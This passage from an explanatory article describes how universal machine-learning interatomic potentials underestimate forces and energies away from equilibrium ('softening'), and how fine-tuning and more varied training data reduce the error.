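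### Calculating forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a formula that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and elements. The force on each atom is the negative slope of this energy with respect to the atom's position. Simulations of materials calculate these forces at every time step. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is too slow for large simulations, so researchers train neural networks to predict its results. Universal potentials are such networks that cover most of the periodic table.

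DFT with fixed settings gives one result for each arrangement of atoms, so the best possible fit has no error in any regime, as was true for the gravity-wave emulators.

The early universal potentials learned mainly from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals. Most of its calculations are relaxations, which start from a guess at the crystal structure and move the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish. The structures they produce are therefore close to equilibrium, where the energy is lowest and forces are small. The database has few or no examples of surfaces, missing atoms or atoms moving between sites.

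### Energies and forces that are too small

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on such structures. All three had errors in the same direction, an effect the researchers call softening.

| Test | Cases | Result compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
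| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low, with a few exceptions |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in over 90% |
| Energy barrier for a moving magnesium ion | About 470 paths | Mostly too low, with mean absolute errors of 0.30 to 0.49 eV |

The errors in the barriers can cause large errors in predicted crossing rates. The rate at which an ion crosses a barrier of height B is roughly proportional to exp(−B/kT), where kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. If the predicted barrier is 0.30 eV too low, the predicted rate is about 100,000 times too high.

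To check how general the effect is, Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, took ten structures from each simulation and plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. Purely random errors would give slopes scattered around 1. For each of the three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90 percent of the compounds.

A simple model of one atom shows why training near equilibrium can leave such an error. If the atom is a distance x from its resting position, its energy is approximately ½kx² and the force on it is −kx, where k is the curvature of the energy. A network that learns a curvature of ck instead of k makes every force wrong by the same factor c. Its squared error is

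(1 − c)² k² x²

At a tenth of the displacement, the same mistake in the curvature adds only a hundredth as much to the loss. Training on small displacements therefore does little to correct the curvature, and the resulting error becomes large only when the atoms move further. The two kinds of error in the tests are also linked in the model, because vibration frequency is proportional to the square root of k. A curvature 14 percent too low gives a frequency about 7 percent too low.

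In the journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), Deng and colleagues attribute the softening mainly to this underestimated curvature, which they say occurs because the training structures are concentrated near equilibrium.

### Correcting the forces with one structure or ten

If all the forces are too small by the same factor, multiplying the predicted energy by one number corrects them. Deng and colleagues tried this with CHGNet on a lithium compound, Li₂B₃PO₈. They fitted the multiplier to a single high-energy structure and tested it on 100 others from the same simulation. The slope rose from 0.86 to 0.97, and the mean absolute error in the forces fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. A single structure provides more data than the phrase suggests, because each of its 14 or more atoms contributes three force components.

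This correction does little harm near equilibrium, because a force of zero stays zero under any multiplier. But it rescales the energies of stable structures, so a multiplier fitted to one compound is better for simulating that compound than for comparing energies between compounds.

The multiplier also leaves most of the error uncorrected. Even setting the slope to exactly 1 would have reduced the error only to 0.162, and a similar correction removed about 15 percent of the error across the 1,000 compounds. Softening therefore contributes consistently to the error but is not the largest part of it. Fine-tuning all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures of the lithium compound reduced the error further, to 0.125, a third below its original value.

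Later work supports the finding that small additions can help. Grandel, Benner and George (2026), in *Targeted fine-tuning of machine-learning interatomic potentials for phonons and phase transitions*, found that fine-tuning on as few as ten structures per material substantially improved predictions of vibrations and related properties. One of their methods retrains only the first two layers that build the network's internal representation, and penalises large changes in parameters from their pretrained values. The penalty helps preserve what the network learned from its much larger original dataset.

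### Potentials trained further from equilibrium

Developers have also changed the original training data. *MP-ALOE* (2025) presents a dataset mostly of structures away from equilibrium. To test for softening, its developers moved every atom in 1,000 structures in a random direction by 5 percent of the average distance between atoms, about half the displacement at which a crystal typically melts. Potentials trained on MP-ALOE or on MatPES, another recent dataset, no longer appeared to underestimate the forces systematically, and the one trained on MatPES was moderately more accurate.

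A varied training set can be small. In *PET-MAD as a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*, Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues (2025) started from stable inorganic and organic solids and systematically modified them to diversify the arrangements of atoms. Their potential was competitive with the leading ones despite its small training set.

Larger rearrangements of atoms remain difficult. Following an atom over an energy barrier is a much harder test than moving every atom by 5 percent. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (Hänseroth, Flötotto and Dreßler, 2026) compared five universal potentials on seven chemically different systems. Without further training, the potentials did not reliably reproduce chemical reactions, the movement of atoms through a material or processes with high energy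 barriers. One example was the jump of a vacancy, the gap left by a missing sulphur atom, in molybdenum disulphide. Good scores on standard benchmarks did not guarantee accuracy on these processes.

Hänseroth and colleagues instead use the universal potentials to generate new training data. They run a long simulation with a universal potential, recalculate the forces for a selection of the resulting structures with DFT, and train a potential for the simulated material on the corrected values. The structures may be somewhat unrealistic if the universal potential is too soft, but their labels come from DFT. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an iterative version that fine-tunes the potential at fixed intervals, so that later structures come from an improved model.

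### Why ten structures help one task and not the other

Lang and colleagues' training set probably already contains millions of tall trees, so adding ten more would make no practical difference. The network has difficulty because tall forests of different heights can look alike, a problem similar to the weak salinity signal in cold water. Sharper images, texture and radar can distinguish some of these forests, and extra weight or examples can then help the network use that information.

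The atomic potentials already receive the inputs they need to tell structures apart, so a new DFT calculation can correct them without forcing a compromise between two structures that look the same. The correction takes little new data because the network learned most of the energy surface in pretraining. Deng and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch needed substantially more data to reach the same accuracy. As in the experiments that compared reweighting with new data, the new structures add information that reweighting the old ones could not.

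Ten structures are enough only when the remaining error follows a simple pattern. The evidence is strongest for atoms vibrating within one material. A reaction that breaks bonds may need examples along its whole path, and the correction for one material may not work for another.

### Other possible causes

Neither set of results proves that imbalance caused the original errors, because released models differ in many ways. MACE-MP-0 and CHGNet trained on the same 1.58 million structures, yet MACE-MP-0, which has about 11 times as many parameters, showed less softening. The network's size or design must therefore affect softening, in addition to the training data.

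Comparing models within one family gives better evidence about the data. Deng and colleagues point out that GNoME, a potential from Google DeepMind, showed pronounced softening when trained on M3GNet's dataset. Training on 89 million structures reduced the softening but did not eliminate it. The larger dataset changed both the variety of structures and their number, so even this comparison does not show whether the balance of the data or its quantity made the difference.

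Faulty labels can produce similar errors. The Materials Project applies a correction to certain metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present, which creates two incompatible energy surfaces. Potentials trained on both interpolate between them and can underestimate the strength of these metals' bonds. Reweighting rare structures would not remove that inconsistency.

Forest maps have a similar alignment problem. The GEDI data that Lang and colleagues used could be misplaced by 15 to 20 metres, so some images of tall trees were labelled with the height of a neighbouring clearing. Brandt and colleagues found that more than half the images in their main dataset were misaligned with the laser data by at least five pixels, or about 3 metres. Networks trained on misaligned pairs made blurred, conservative predictions. After Brandt and colleagues aligned the images and removed poor ones, the average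 bias fell from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, but the mean absolute error stayed at 3.5 metres.

To isolate the effect of imbalance, researchers would have to retrain one network on datasets of the same size and quality, changing only the share of tall trees or displaced atoms. Brandt and colleagues' sampling experiment came close to this for forests. It improved height predictions for the tallest trees but did not remove the bias in them.
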